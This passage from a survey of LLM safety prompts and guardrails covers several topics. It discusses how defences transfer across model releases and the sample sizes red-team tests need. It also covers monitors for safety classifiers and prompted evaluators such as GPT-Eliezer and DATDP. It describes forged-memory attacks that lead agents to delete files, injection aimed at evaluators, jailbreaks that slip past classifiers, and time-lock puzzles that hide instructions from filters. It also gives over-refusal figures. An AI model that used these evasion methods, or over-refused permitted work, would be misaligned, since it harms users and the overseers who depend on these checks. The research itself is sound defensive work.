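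Leong also found that newer models were often safer even with no defence added. In a test using pre-written conversations, attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on Gemini 2.5 models but at most 2.5% of the time on Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash. Attack success rates on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models still ranged from 0% to 72%.

These results need independent confirmation. Leong worked alone and released no data, and nobody else has replicated them. The calls went through an institution's gateway, so the model names are not fully certain. The second version of the paper, from October 2026, withdraws several claims from the first, including that GPT-4.1-mini recognised the forgery in 98.7% of trials and called the tool in 99.3%. The program that counted recognition searched for keywords, and most of its matches were in sentences saying there was no sign of forgery. Leong also no longer relies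 on an earlier comparison of defences across models, because the records of the individual trials are missing. The records for the 100% to 1% result and the adaptive attack still exist, and an AI auditing agent has recalculated both from them.

### One instruction on older and newer models

Leong's October experiments also tested how models of different ages responded to a written instruction to examine their memory for signs of forgery before acting. A short version ended by asking for the findings, and a longer one ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request. The table shows how many times out of 150 each model called the deletion tool.

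| Model | No instruction | Short version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 150 | 135 | 150 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 150 | 6 | 150 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 150 | 10 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 0 |

On the newer models, both versions stopped every deletion. On GPT-4.1-mini, the short version stopped nearly all of them and the longer one stopped none. The two GPT-4.1 models are small as well as old, so the Gemini Pro models make a fairer comparison, and they show the same pattern. If anything, the exact wording mattered less on newer models. But each set of 150 trials used only ten forged records, repeated 15 times, and Leong ran them all on one day. The table compares how one instruction works on old and new models, but it doesn't test what happens when a developer tunes a prompt on an old model and then moves it to a new one.

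Leong also repeated an earlier experiment with its original instruction and script. On GPT-4.1-mini, the instruction was useless both times, with 149 deletions in 150 trials at first and 150 in October. On GPT-5.4, it reduced deletions by only 16.8% in the first run but prevented all of them in October, when the model still deleted files in every valid trial without the instruction. GPT-5.5 showed a similar improvement, but 95 of its 150 original trials had failed for technical reasons. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to following one written instruction over time, though it covers only a few months and the same model names. It suggests that an instruction can become more effective without anyone editing it.

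In another experiment, Leong tested the same safety rule on three OpenAI models. The system prompt gave the assistant read-only access, but the user asked it to delete something. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 all obeyed the rule in each of 50 trials. When a forged record indicated that the restriction no longer applied, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the deletion in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in three and GPT-5.5 in none.

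The rule held up better on the later models, at least against this attack. The experiment had no runs without the rule, so it cannot show how much the rule contributed on each model. GPT-5.5 might have ignored the forged record even without the rule.

### When a published test enters the training data

Repeating one public test on every new release can mislead people about how safety changes over time, because later models may have seen the test in training. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* examines this problem. In its title, "safety prompt" means a request that tests a model, not a guardrail, so the experiment measures the models' own safety.

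The test is a scenario from November 2023 in which a model under pressure can use inside information to trade shares. Aithos rewrote it 200 times without changing its meaning, making 50 versions much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Aithos gave each model each version 100 times and counted how often the model made the illegal trade.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused the trade every time. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published text and about as often with versions of similar length, but almost never with much shorter versions and rarely with much longer ones. Llama 3.3 made it in over 85% of runs with the published text and almost never with much shorter versions. With longer versions, its rate was high but varied widely.

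In these results, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 looked less safe on the published text than on many of the new versions. Training on a published test would normally be expected to make a model look safer than it is, because the model could learn to refuse that one scenario while still going along with similar ones. Someone who repeated the test on each release would then see the results improve and could wrongly conclude that a safeguard was lasting well. In both cases, a single familiar text is a poor guide to the model's general behaviour.

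It is far from certain that training data caused the effect. Claude Haiku 3 also did worse with the published text and versions of similar length, even though its training data should predate the test. Aithos suggests that the published wording may simply tend to produce the illegal trade. This is plausible because the scenario became known after GPT-4 often failed it. The test also compares one text with averages over groups of 50, so models may have done just as badly with some individual versions.

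The same problem could affect tests of guardrails. Researchers published the self-reminder in 2023, along with many of the jailbreaks they used to test it, and a new model may have been trained on both. If it had learned to refuse those jailbreaks, they would succeed less often even without the reminder, leaving the reminder little to prevent. The model might also respond unusually strongly to the reminder's exact wording. Testing several rewordings of both the reminder and the attacks would help reveal these effects, but none of these studies did so.

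### What providers say about old prompts

Providers advise developers on moving prompts to newer models. Most of this advice concerns the quality of ordinary work, but some also applies to safety prompts.

Old instructions can become too strong for newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did. An instruction that begins "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" may have been necessary for a model that used the tool too rarely, but could make a newer one use it too often. The guide recommends a plain "Use this tool when" instead. An emphatic rule about refusing could likewise make a newer model refuse too often, though the guide gives no measurements of this.

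The guide also lists literal instruction following among the behaviours to check on Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Suppose the customer-service assistant has a rule never to discuss access to accounts. An older model might have treated this as a rule against helping with break-ins. A model that follows the rule literally might refuse to help a customer who has forgotten their own password.

Contradictory instructions are another problem. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic reports that records of its staff using Claude Code, its programming assistant, showed that a single request could contain one instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. The model usually worked out what the user wanted but needed more reasoning to do so. The AI Algorithm newsletter's *OpenAI Says You're Probably Prompting GPT-5.6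 The Wrong Way* describes a similar warning from OpenAI that older models often followed one of two conflicting rules and ignored the other, whereas GPT-5.6 tries to reconcile them. A safety prompt that worked only because the old model ignored a badly written rule could behave differently on such a model.

Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some of the old guidance was especially strict to prevent serious mistakes, such as deleting files, but the company found that newer models could use their own judgement in many of these cases. However, it reports only coding results, which are weak evidence that a developer can safely delete a rule against something rare and harmful.

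OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly tells developers not to carry over every old instruction, because many describe how to do the work in too much detail. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that OpenAI recommends starting with the smallest prompt that still does the job. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* for GPT-6.2 says to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", since the model is more concise by default.

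This advice is risky if a developer tests the shortened prompt only on ordinary tasks. Most customers never attack the customer-service assistant, so it would handle their requests just as well without the safety rules, and the rules would look unnecessary. The developer can find out whether the new model still needs them only by testing it with attacks.

Providers also do not always recommend fewer rules. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests reconsidering which guardrails are still necessary, but recommends stating clearly what the model should not do. Fable 5 occasionally takes actions nobody asked for, such as drafting an email. A prompt written for an older model may lack a rule against something that model never did.

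Some changes can make part of a prompt fail completely. Developers could once write the beginning of Claude's reply for the model to continue, and some used this to repeat reminders during long conversations. Since the Claude 4.6 models, such requests return an error, and Anthropic advises putting the reminders in the user's message instead. On Fable 5, an instruction to write out its internal reasoning in the answer can trigger a refusal. A safety prompt that asks the model to explain its reasoning about possible harm before every answer could therefore cause refusals of harmless requests.

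Anthropic uses different wordings of the same safety rule for different models. *Prompting best practices* gives four wordings of a block of text for applications where people may ask about medicine doses, and tells developers to copy the one for their model exactly. The block tells Claude to take a child's dose from the product's label, not from memory. One wording begins by telling Claude to search for the label and forbids giving any amount for a child without the label. Another adds that adults asking about their own medicine should get the standard dose, perhaps because a stricter wording had made the model too cautious with them.

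The guide includes no test results for the four wordings, so it is unclear how much worse the wrong one would perform. But Anthropic maintains several versions even though it can test all of its own models, which suggests that it does not expect one wording to work equally well on all of them. Anthropic also tells developers to test any technique described for a particular model before using it on another.

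### Pairs of releases, but no long series

None of these studies and guides tests several releases of a model both with and without the same safety prompt. They include only a few comparisons between an older model and a newer one. The self-reminder stopped a similar share of otherwise successful attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zheng, Yin and colleagues' short safety prompt worked much better on the second version of Mistral's chat model than on the first. But the safety rules that lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B raised it on the newer Qwen3.6.

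Together with Leong's results, these comparisons give no sign that safety prompts generally become less effective on newer models. But they are far too few to rule this out, especially since prompts vary so much in their effect even among models of the same period. In several comparisons, the newer model also differs in size or design.

A longer series of tests could use the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for each model in its consumer applications, including past versions (Willison, 2026). Even a single model's prompt can change, as Claude Haiku 4.5's did in January 2026, three months after the original.

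The old models are harder to obtain. Anthropic has already retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, for example.

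## Choosing and re-testing a safety prompt for a new model

When a provider retires a model, developers who use it have to switch to another, whether or not their safety prompts work on the new one. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, puts the time between these moves at roughly 12 months. Developers can keep the old prompt, borrow a defence that works on a similar model or write a new prompt, but they have to test these options to find out which is best.

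*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases and rerunning it whenever the model or prompt changes, to catch problems such as weakened refusals. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio does this for its ordinary prompts. Tursio runs the tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail and repeats until everything passes. Its first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

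### Borrowing a defence from a similar model

Trying many defences on every new model takes a lot of work. Helm and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose one from the model's behaviour. They collected answers to 2,622 prompts, about a tenth of them harmless, from 82 models by 24 providers. They then turned the answers into positions in a space:

1. Every model answers the same m prompts.
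2. A separate embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers. Answers with similar content get similar lists.
3. The distance between models A and B is

   D = √[(1/m) · Σ ‖aⱼ − bⱼ‖²]

   where aⱼ and bⱼ are the two models' lists for prompt j, averaged if a model answers more than once.
4. A standard technique called multidimensional scaling gives each model a point in a space with few dimensions, so that the distances between points match D as closely as possible.

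The researchers call the result a behavioural geometry. Two models lie close together if they answer in similar ways, even if different companies made them.

Helm and colleagues used a single example refusal as the defence. For each of 23 development models, they tried 220 examples and kept the one that lowered the attack success rate most. They then tested the chosen examples on other models with 550 attacks. Under their nearest-neighbour rule, a new model gets the example that worked best on the closest development model.

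The nearest-neighbour rule seems to work slightly better than taking the example from a development model by the same provider. Across the 30 tested models that had such a development model, the rule lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points on average, compared with 28.6 for the same-provider choice. These figures come from a keyword check for refusal phrases, under which the rule's lead ranged from 2.0 to 4.1 points depending on the number of dimensions. When a language model judged the answers, the lead was only 0.9 points (22.1 against 21.2).

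Three well-chosen development models were nearly as good as all 23. They gave 93% of the full reduction under the keyword check and 99% under the language-model judge, measured on 15 models. Using fewer development models saves many calls, since optimising the defence takes almost 22,000 for each one.

However, simply giving all 15 of those models the single best example lowered attack success by 28.2 points, about as much as the nearest-neighbour rule did (27.6 points). A developer would not know in advance which example was best, but Helm and colleagues conclude that the quality of the available examples limits the results more than the choice of development model does.

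Evaluators can also use the geometry as an early warning. The best combination of methods predicted a new model's attack success rate from answers to only five prompts, to within 10.8 points on average. That is accurate enough to pick out models that need attention, but far too rough to decide whether a safety prompt works.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested one model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts. Some contained safety rules, while others set a tone, a role or an output format. The attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. The nearest-neighbour rule beat a random choice of development version by only one point here, partly because the same example was best for almost half of the development versions. The wide range is more useful to developers, because it suggests that they should repeat their safety tests after any substantial edit to the system prompt,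 even if the model stays the same.

All these results concern example refusals. Helm and colleagues did not test whether written rules also transfer best between models that behave alike.

### Whether a provider's next release resembles its last

Helm and colleagues' results give little support for expecting a safety prompt to transfer well to the same provider's next model. Under the keyword check, an example optimised on a model from the same provider worked no better than one optimised on a randomly chosen development model.

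The researchers also grouped the 82 models by behaviour. The smallest group contained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-5 and Inflection 3 Productivity, which come from three different companies and refused nearly every attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell into a different group, and so did the earlier GLM-4.5. The groups are not sharply separated, so the division is rough. The comparison by provider also mixes models of different sizes and ages, and Helm and colleagues did not test successive releases in order.

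Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested successive releases, although they measured ability rather than safety. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times and changing only the model. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

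On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the average score rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, yet 8.3% of the prompts got reliably worse results. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points, but almost all of the drop disappeared when the scoring ignored superficial differences in format. This could matter for a safety prompt that demands an exact reply, such as "Refused.", for another program to read. The new model might still refuse, but in a form the program does not recognise.

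The prompt affects how much a model's behaviour changes between versions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested several versions of six model families on judging search results, using two prompts. New versions misjudged some results that older ones had judged correctly, and for nearly all families these errors were much more common with one prompt than the other.

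### How many attacks a test needs

Suppose the developer of the customer-service assistant runs 300 attacks against the new model with the old safety prompt, and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model resists all 300 attacks in a test, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on 520 attacks, the size of AdvBench, lowers the bound to 0.57%. That may be good enough for a common, minor harm but not for a rare, serious one. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would still pass a 520-attack test 59% of the time.

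Comparing two models takes more trials than setting a bound for one. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual formula for the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real difference, called the power, at 80%.

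| Rates to tell apart | Trials per model |
|---|---|
| 15% and 30% | about 120 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 3% | about 770 |
| 0.5% and 1% | about 4,670 |

A developer can detect a large loss of protection with few trials, but detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 3% takes many more, even though that rise triples the number of successful attacks. With 300 trials per model, the developer would expect about three successful attacks on the old model and nine on the new one, and would detect the difference only about 40% of the time.

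Running the same attacks on both models makes better use of them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses McNemar's test for such paired results:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of attacks that succeed only on the first model and c the number that succeed only on the second. Suppose 8 of 770 attacks succeed on the old model and 23 on the new one, including 4 that succeed on both. Then b is 4, c is 19 and χ² is 9.8, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

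These calculations assume independent trials, but test sets often contain many variants of the same attack. Kaur gives a standard correction:

effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of variants per attack and ρ measures how similar their results are. If 770 attacks consist of 77 basic ones with ten variants each, and ρ is 0.1, they are worth only about 405 independent trials. An adaptive attacker who adjusts each attempt to the last reply has completed one trial, not a hundred, after a hundred messages.

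A bound also applies only to the kinds of attack tested, and it can go out of date. The system behind a model name can change within weeks, so the developer should repeat the test regularly, even when the provider has announced no change.

### Harmless requests and the cost of testing

The developer also has to measure over-refusal. Helm and colleagues chose their examples only for how well they stopped attacks, and the share of harmless requests that the development models answered fell from 73% to 41% (or from 68% to 47% when scored by the language-model judge). The gain in safety on new attacks was about as large as the drop in harmless requests answered.

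Small samples can hide such a loss. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) tested a safeguard for AI agents on 30 harmless tasks in each of 15 combinations of model and setting. Overall, the safeguard reduced usefulness by about three points, but 30 tasks were too few to confirm a loss in any one combination. A prompt that causes no refusals in 30 harmless requests could still have a true over-refusal rate of up to 9.5%. To detect a rise in over-refusal from 5% to 10%, the developer needs about 430 harmless requests per model.

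Testing 770 attacks and 430 harmless requests, each with and without the prompt, takes 2,400 calls to the new model. Helm and colleagues paid about $1,000 for 1.5 million calls, so 2,400 calls at that price would cost $1.60. Their answers were short and many of their models were cheap, but even at a hundred times the price per call, the total would be only $160. Writing good attacks, checking the judge's decisions and revising the prompt are likely to cost far more. *AI Assurance* (2026) adds that one user request may pass through several prompts, such as one that checks safety and one that rewrites the question, and that the developer must re-test each of them.

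If the old prompt fails and the developer tries several replacements, the final test should use new attacks. The highest score among many prompts is usually partly due to luck on the attacks used to compare them.

### Noticing a change after deployment

Users may later send inputs that no test anticipated. Many systems score each input with a guard model, also called a safety classifier, and those scores can reveal a change. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with an equally long reference set from the start. (Leong has also studied attacks on models' memory.) The monitor calculates

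D = largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 65% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.30. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold set on harmless inputs.

Leong ran 800 trials with four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased requests and a mixture of languages. In each trial, 300 changed inputs followed 500 harmless ones. The monitor detected the change correctly in 86.8% of trials, and the remaining trials all involved false alarms. With the shorter window, detection took about 40 inputs on average. The delay depended on the classifier, and for paraphrased requests it was 28 inputs with DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned model, and 70 with Llama Guard.

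The monitor detects changes in scores, but a change does not necessarily mean that the classifier has become less accurate. Most of the changed inputs were harmful and the reference inputs were not, so the scores would have shifted even if the classifier had classified every input correctly. Ordinary variety in the inputs can also trigger the monitor. When Leong added harmless code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on similar traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

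More seriously, the monitor can miss a successful attack. Some attacks made DeBERTa score harmful text as low as harmless text, and the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A second classifier can help. Llama Guard's scores exposed 37 of 49 harmful inputs that DeBERTa had passed after an attack.

Leong suggests that different tokenisers may be one reason why attacks on one classifier often fail on another. In 100 random sequences, 20 DeBERTa tokens became about 35 Llama Guard tokens. An attacker who changes one token for DeBERTa may therefore change several for Llama Guard, although Leong did not test whether this explains the failures. The ratio could be quite different for ordinary text, but a developer should still not assume that a limit of 20 tokens allows the same amount of text in both models.

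A classifier can also fail because the model underneath it changes. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained classifiers on the vectors that a language model produces for each text, then added noise to imitate an update. The classifiers' ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing, while their average confidence fell by only 14%. The researchers describe the noise as 2% of the vector's length, but their formula for random noise adds that much to each of roughly 900 numbers, which amounts to about 60% of the length. A real update might do less harm, but a developer cannot rely on the classifier's confidence to detect the damage.

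Replacing the model behind a safety check can cause a simpler failure. Leong asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score inputs for safety, with a limit of 16 tokens each. None returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because they used all their tokens for reasoning. The scoring program replaced the empty answers with a default score, so the check appeared to be working. A developer who switches to a reasoning model should raise the token limit and treat an empty answer as a failed check.

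## The argument for simple, reusable defences

If developers have to revise and re-test their safety prompts for every new model, they may do better with defences that depend less on the particular model. One such defence is a prompted evaluator, a general language model that judges whether a request is dangerous before another model answers it. The evaluator's instructions can be a few sentences of plain English.

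### The case for reuse

The argument starts from the cost of repeating work. Suppose the customer-service assistant runs on n different models over the years, and a defence takes D days to design and T days to test on each model. Then the total is

tailored defence = n(D + T)

reusable defence = D + nT

If a defence takes ten days to design and two days to test on each model, covering four models takes 48 days with a tailored defence for each and 18 days with one reusable defence. Both approaches require testing on every model, so reuse saves only design time, and it saves nothing if the reused defence doesn't work.

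The saving also depends on how much of the defence is specific to one model. DefensiveTokens consist entirely of numbers trained for a single model, so a developer has to train new ones after an upgrade. A plain instruction to an evaluator may need only small changes, or none.

A separate evaluator has a further advantage. It judges requests in the same way whichever model answers them, so a developer can replace the answering model without touching the evaluator, or improve the evaluator alone. If the evaluator lets through a share m of dangerous requests and the answering model complies with a share a of those, then

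share of dangerous requests answered = m × a

An upgrade may raise a from 10% to 20%, but it leaves m unchanged. If the developer runs an open model as the evaluator, no provider can withdraw it.

All this is useful only if m is small. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that it should be, because a jailbreak must be clear enough for the answering model to give a harmful answer, but must also hide its purpose from the evaluator. These requirements conflict because the evaluator can usually recognise the purpose of a request that is clear enough to answer.

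This reasoning is most convincing for requests in strange spellings or encodings, because an evaluator can draw on everything the model has learned about language. It is less convincing when a request is clearly worded but its purpose is unclear. Any model can interpret a request for a persuasive article about immigration, but interpreting the request doesn't settle whether the article would do harm.

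### GPT-Eliezer

The idea goes back to the first days of ChatGPT. Aligned AI's 2022 blog post *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* proposed that a second, fully separate model check each request before ChatGPT received it. In the test, ChatGPT itself was the evaluator. Its instructions were to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, and to decide whether each request was safe to pass on, given that malicious hackers had written some of them.

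The evaluator rejected requests for burglary advice in a poem and for drug recipes in a story, and accepted a question about the time in Genoa. Aligned AI preferred this approach to patching individual jailbreaks because a more capable model would follow the evaluator's instructions better and so detect more attacks. The company estimated a 95% chance that someone would break the exact version within a week, and a 70% chance that variants would help with the safety of AI below superintelligence.

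Readers soon found problems. Several got requests past the evaluator by including text addressed to it, a form of prompt injection. One reader tried four harmless requests, including one for ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday, and the evaluator rejected all of them. Others objected that a second model could double the cost of each request, or asked why the supervising model would be easier to make trustworthy than the model it supervised.

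Readers also noticed that the evaluator gave its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation could not improve the verdict. Another reader replaced Yudkowsky with "an AI researcher" and asked for no explanation. That version accepted the harmless requests he tried and still rejected the malicious ones.

### Asking several times

Defense Against the Dark Prompts (DATDP) is a later version of the same idea, by a team that includes both founders of Aligned AI. It drops the Yudkowsky role and reverses the order, so the evaluator reasons step by step before answering "yes" or "no". A "yes" means the request could be dangerous to answer or an attempt to trick the model.

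The evaluator judges each request N times. Every "yes" adds 2 to the score and every "no" subtracts 1. With k "yes" verdicts, the score is

2k − (N − k) = 3k − N

DATDP blocks the request if the score is positive, which happens when more than a third of the verdicts are "yes" (at least two out of five, or nine out of 25).

Repetition helps because a model's verdicts vary from run to run. If each run flags a request with probability p, the chance of blocking it is

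P(block) = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than N/3

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of N. For a dangerous request with p = 0.6 and five runs, it is easier to subtract the chance of getting no "yes" or only one:

1 − 0.4⁵ − 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.913

Five runs therefore block the request 91% of the time, compared with 60% for a single run. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

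| Chance of "yes" in each run | Blocked with 5 runs | Blocked with 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.3% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 66.3% | 72.6% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 8.1% | under 0.1% |

In the lower rows, repetition makes harmless requests less likely to be blocked. An evaluator that wrongly flags a request in 10% of runs would block it 8% of the time with five runs and almost never with 25. But the same rows apply to a dangerous request that the evaluator usually misjudges. Repetition removes the random variation between runs and leaves the evaluator's usual verdict, so if that verdict is wrong, more runs make the mistake more likely.

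Armstrong and colleagues list the requests that their evaluators missed, and some look like consistent errors. In one set of 1,000 altered requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed five. Four of these received one "yes" in five runs, and the fifth received none. If the true chance of a "yes" for those four was about 20%, using 25 runs instead of five would have made DATDP less likely to block them. Blocking after a single "yes" would have caught all four, but a harmless request with a 10% chance of a "yes" on each run would then be blocked 41% of the time.

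### Results and limits

The main test used Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that tries many randomly altered versions of a harmful request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet evaluated each request five times. The much smaller Llama-3-8B evaluated each one 25 times because its results varied more, though about 12 runs would have been nearly as good. The table shows the share of requests that DATDP blocked.

| Requests | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3-8B |
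|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 159 | 100% | 98.74% |
| Published jailbreaks that had worked on leading models | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| Altered requests that had jailbroken Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 99.90% | 99.80% |
| Altered requests that had not | 1,000 | 99.50% | 100% |
| Random altered requests | 1,590 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Normal requests | 250 | 0% | 0.40% |

In the third row, Llama-3-8B had given harmful answers to all 1,000 requests, yet as an evaluator it blocked 998 of them. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that current models may already be able to defeat many jailbreaks if developers use them differently. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, found a similar gap. Models often answered requests that they had themselves classified as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half the time for Mistral Large.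 This gap fits the evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

Armstrong and colleagues emphasise that the small model did almost as well as the large one, which would make the method affordable for many systems. They compare the method to proposals in which a weaker but trusted model monitors a stronger one. They also suggest judging the answer as well as the request. In a first trial, Llama-3-8B blocked only 760 of 1,000 answers to successful jailbreaks, but these included the answers to all three jailbreaks that had got past one of the request evaluators.

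The results are limited because all the requests were text and nearly all the harmful ones were versions of the same 159. The thousands of successes therefore provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Three of the altered requests that Claude missed were versions of a single short request for racist abuse. The two plain requests that Llama-3-8B missed were for one-sided political articles, in clear English. It misjudged them, as we would expect from the weak point in the argument.

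The test used only 250 normal requests, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5% for Claude and 2.2% for Llama-3-8B. Harmless requests that look suspicious would be a harder test. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) put harmless requests in jailbreak wording, and the general models it used as evaluators wrongly flagged a median of 14.2%.

The attack had also searched for requests that worked on an undefended model, and nobody had adapted it to the evaluator. Even against this fixed attack, a low miss rate does not stop an attacker who can try often enough. Of the 795,000 altered requests the researchers generated, 26,946 jailbroke Llama-3-8B. If DATDP missed 0.2% of those, as it did in the sample, about 54 would still succeed.

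### A prompted classifier against a trained one

A direct comparison suggests that a few examples in a prompt can do as much as specialised training. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) protected the model Qwen3-14B with two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. In one version, both classifiers were Gemma 2, a general model with nine billion parameters, prompted with a few worked examples. In another, both were ShieldGemma, a guard model that Google had fine-tuned from the same base model.

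The prompted version did better overall against three attacks on two sets of harmful requests. On ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously and severely harmful requests, it lowered the attack success rate to zero. The researchers compared the classifiers at the same false-alarm rate, setting each one's threshold so that it refused 15% of harmless requests. They consider that rate impractically high for most products, and a stricter limit would probably let more attacks through. They then designed a staged attack against the prompted version, and it succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests.

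The examples are attractive for reuse because a developer could move them to a newer general model in minutes, whereas a guard model would need new training. Mariaccia and colleagues also found that general models with a one-line prompt outperformed the specialised products they tested. But Waibl and colleagues later found that the best trained classifiers had caught up on plain harmful requests.

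### Reuse across images and text

DATDP works only with text, so an upgrade that lets users send pictures would open a way around it. *PRIME Guardrails* describes a design meant to keep working after such changes. A human-readable policy lists the forbidden kinds of content and the action for each, such as refusing the request or rewriting it. Separate detectors score the risk, and a router combines the scores with the policy to choose an action. Two other parts record decisions and test the system for weaknesses.

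The policy can stay the same when the answering model changes. For a text-to-image system, PRIME adds a classifier for harmful images and checks both the written request and the finished image. The rules and the router carry over, but someone still has to supply and test the new classifier. The PRIME abstract reports that the design adds little delay and withstands common attacks, but it gives no figures, so it is better evidence that reuse is possible in principle than that it works well.

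### The evaluator also depends on a prompt

One objection is that a prompted evaluator has the same weakness as a safety prompt, because the effect of its written instructions can differ between models. Waibl and colleagues measured this by giving four general models three versions of the instructions. The shortest asks only whether the request is harmful. The second describes a content moderator's task at more length, and the third adds a list of 11 categories of harm. The table shows how many of 1,400 requests each model classified correctly.

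| Model | Short | Longer | Longer, with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

The longer instructions made Claude ten points more accurate and GPT-5.2 almost eight points less accurate. A developer who tuned the wording for one model and then switched to the other would lose much of the benefit. The AEGIS prompt for detecting hidden instructions in essays had the same problem.

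Defenders of reuse can reply that a developer can change the answering model without changing the evaluator. The developer has to revisit the wording only when replacing the evaluator, and can choose when to do that. Testing is also simpler, because a program can compare the evaluator's "yes" or "no" with the right answer, so nobody has to judge whether a long reply was harmful.

Aligned AI's prediction that evaluators would improve along with the models has proved only partly true. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of older and newer, or smaller and larger, models on jailbreak detection. In five pairs, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms, but it rarely caught more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless requests, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while its detection rate rose only from 76.6% to 77.7%. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2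 but detected 86.4% of attacks instead of 90.5%. Replacing an evaluator with a newer model can therefore reduce false alarms without making the system safer.

Injection remains a problem too. DATDP puts a symbol before and after the request to separate it from the instructions, but the evaluator may still follow instructions placed between the symbols. Giving the evaluator's own instructions higher priority than the request should make it more resistant to injection, to the extent that it has learned to follow that priority.

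### Evaluators weaker than the model they protect

A small evaluator takes little compute to run, and a developer can keep it through several upgrades of the answering model. But each upgrade may let the answering model understand requests that the old evaluator cannot. The claim that the evaluator can judge any request the answering model understands well enough to answer depends on the two models having similar abilities.

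*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives this worry a mathematical form. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that nobody can read it without a set amount of computing time. An attacker could hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. A model with enough time would solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter could not distinguish the prompt from an innocent request. The paper proves that, if such puzzles exist, there are models that no significantly faster filter can fully protect.

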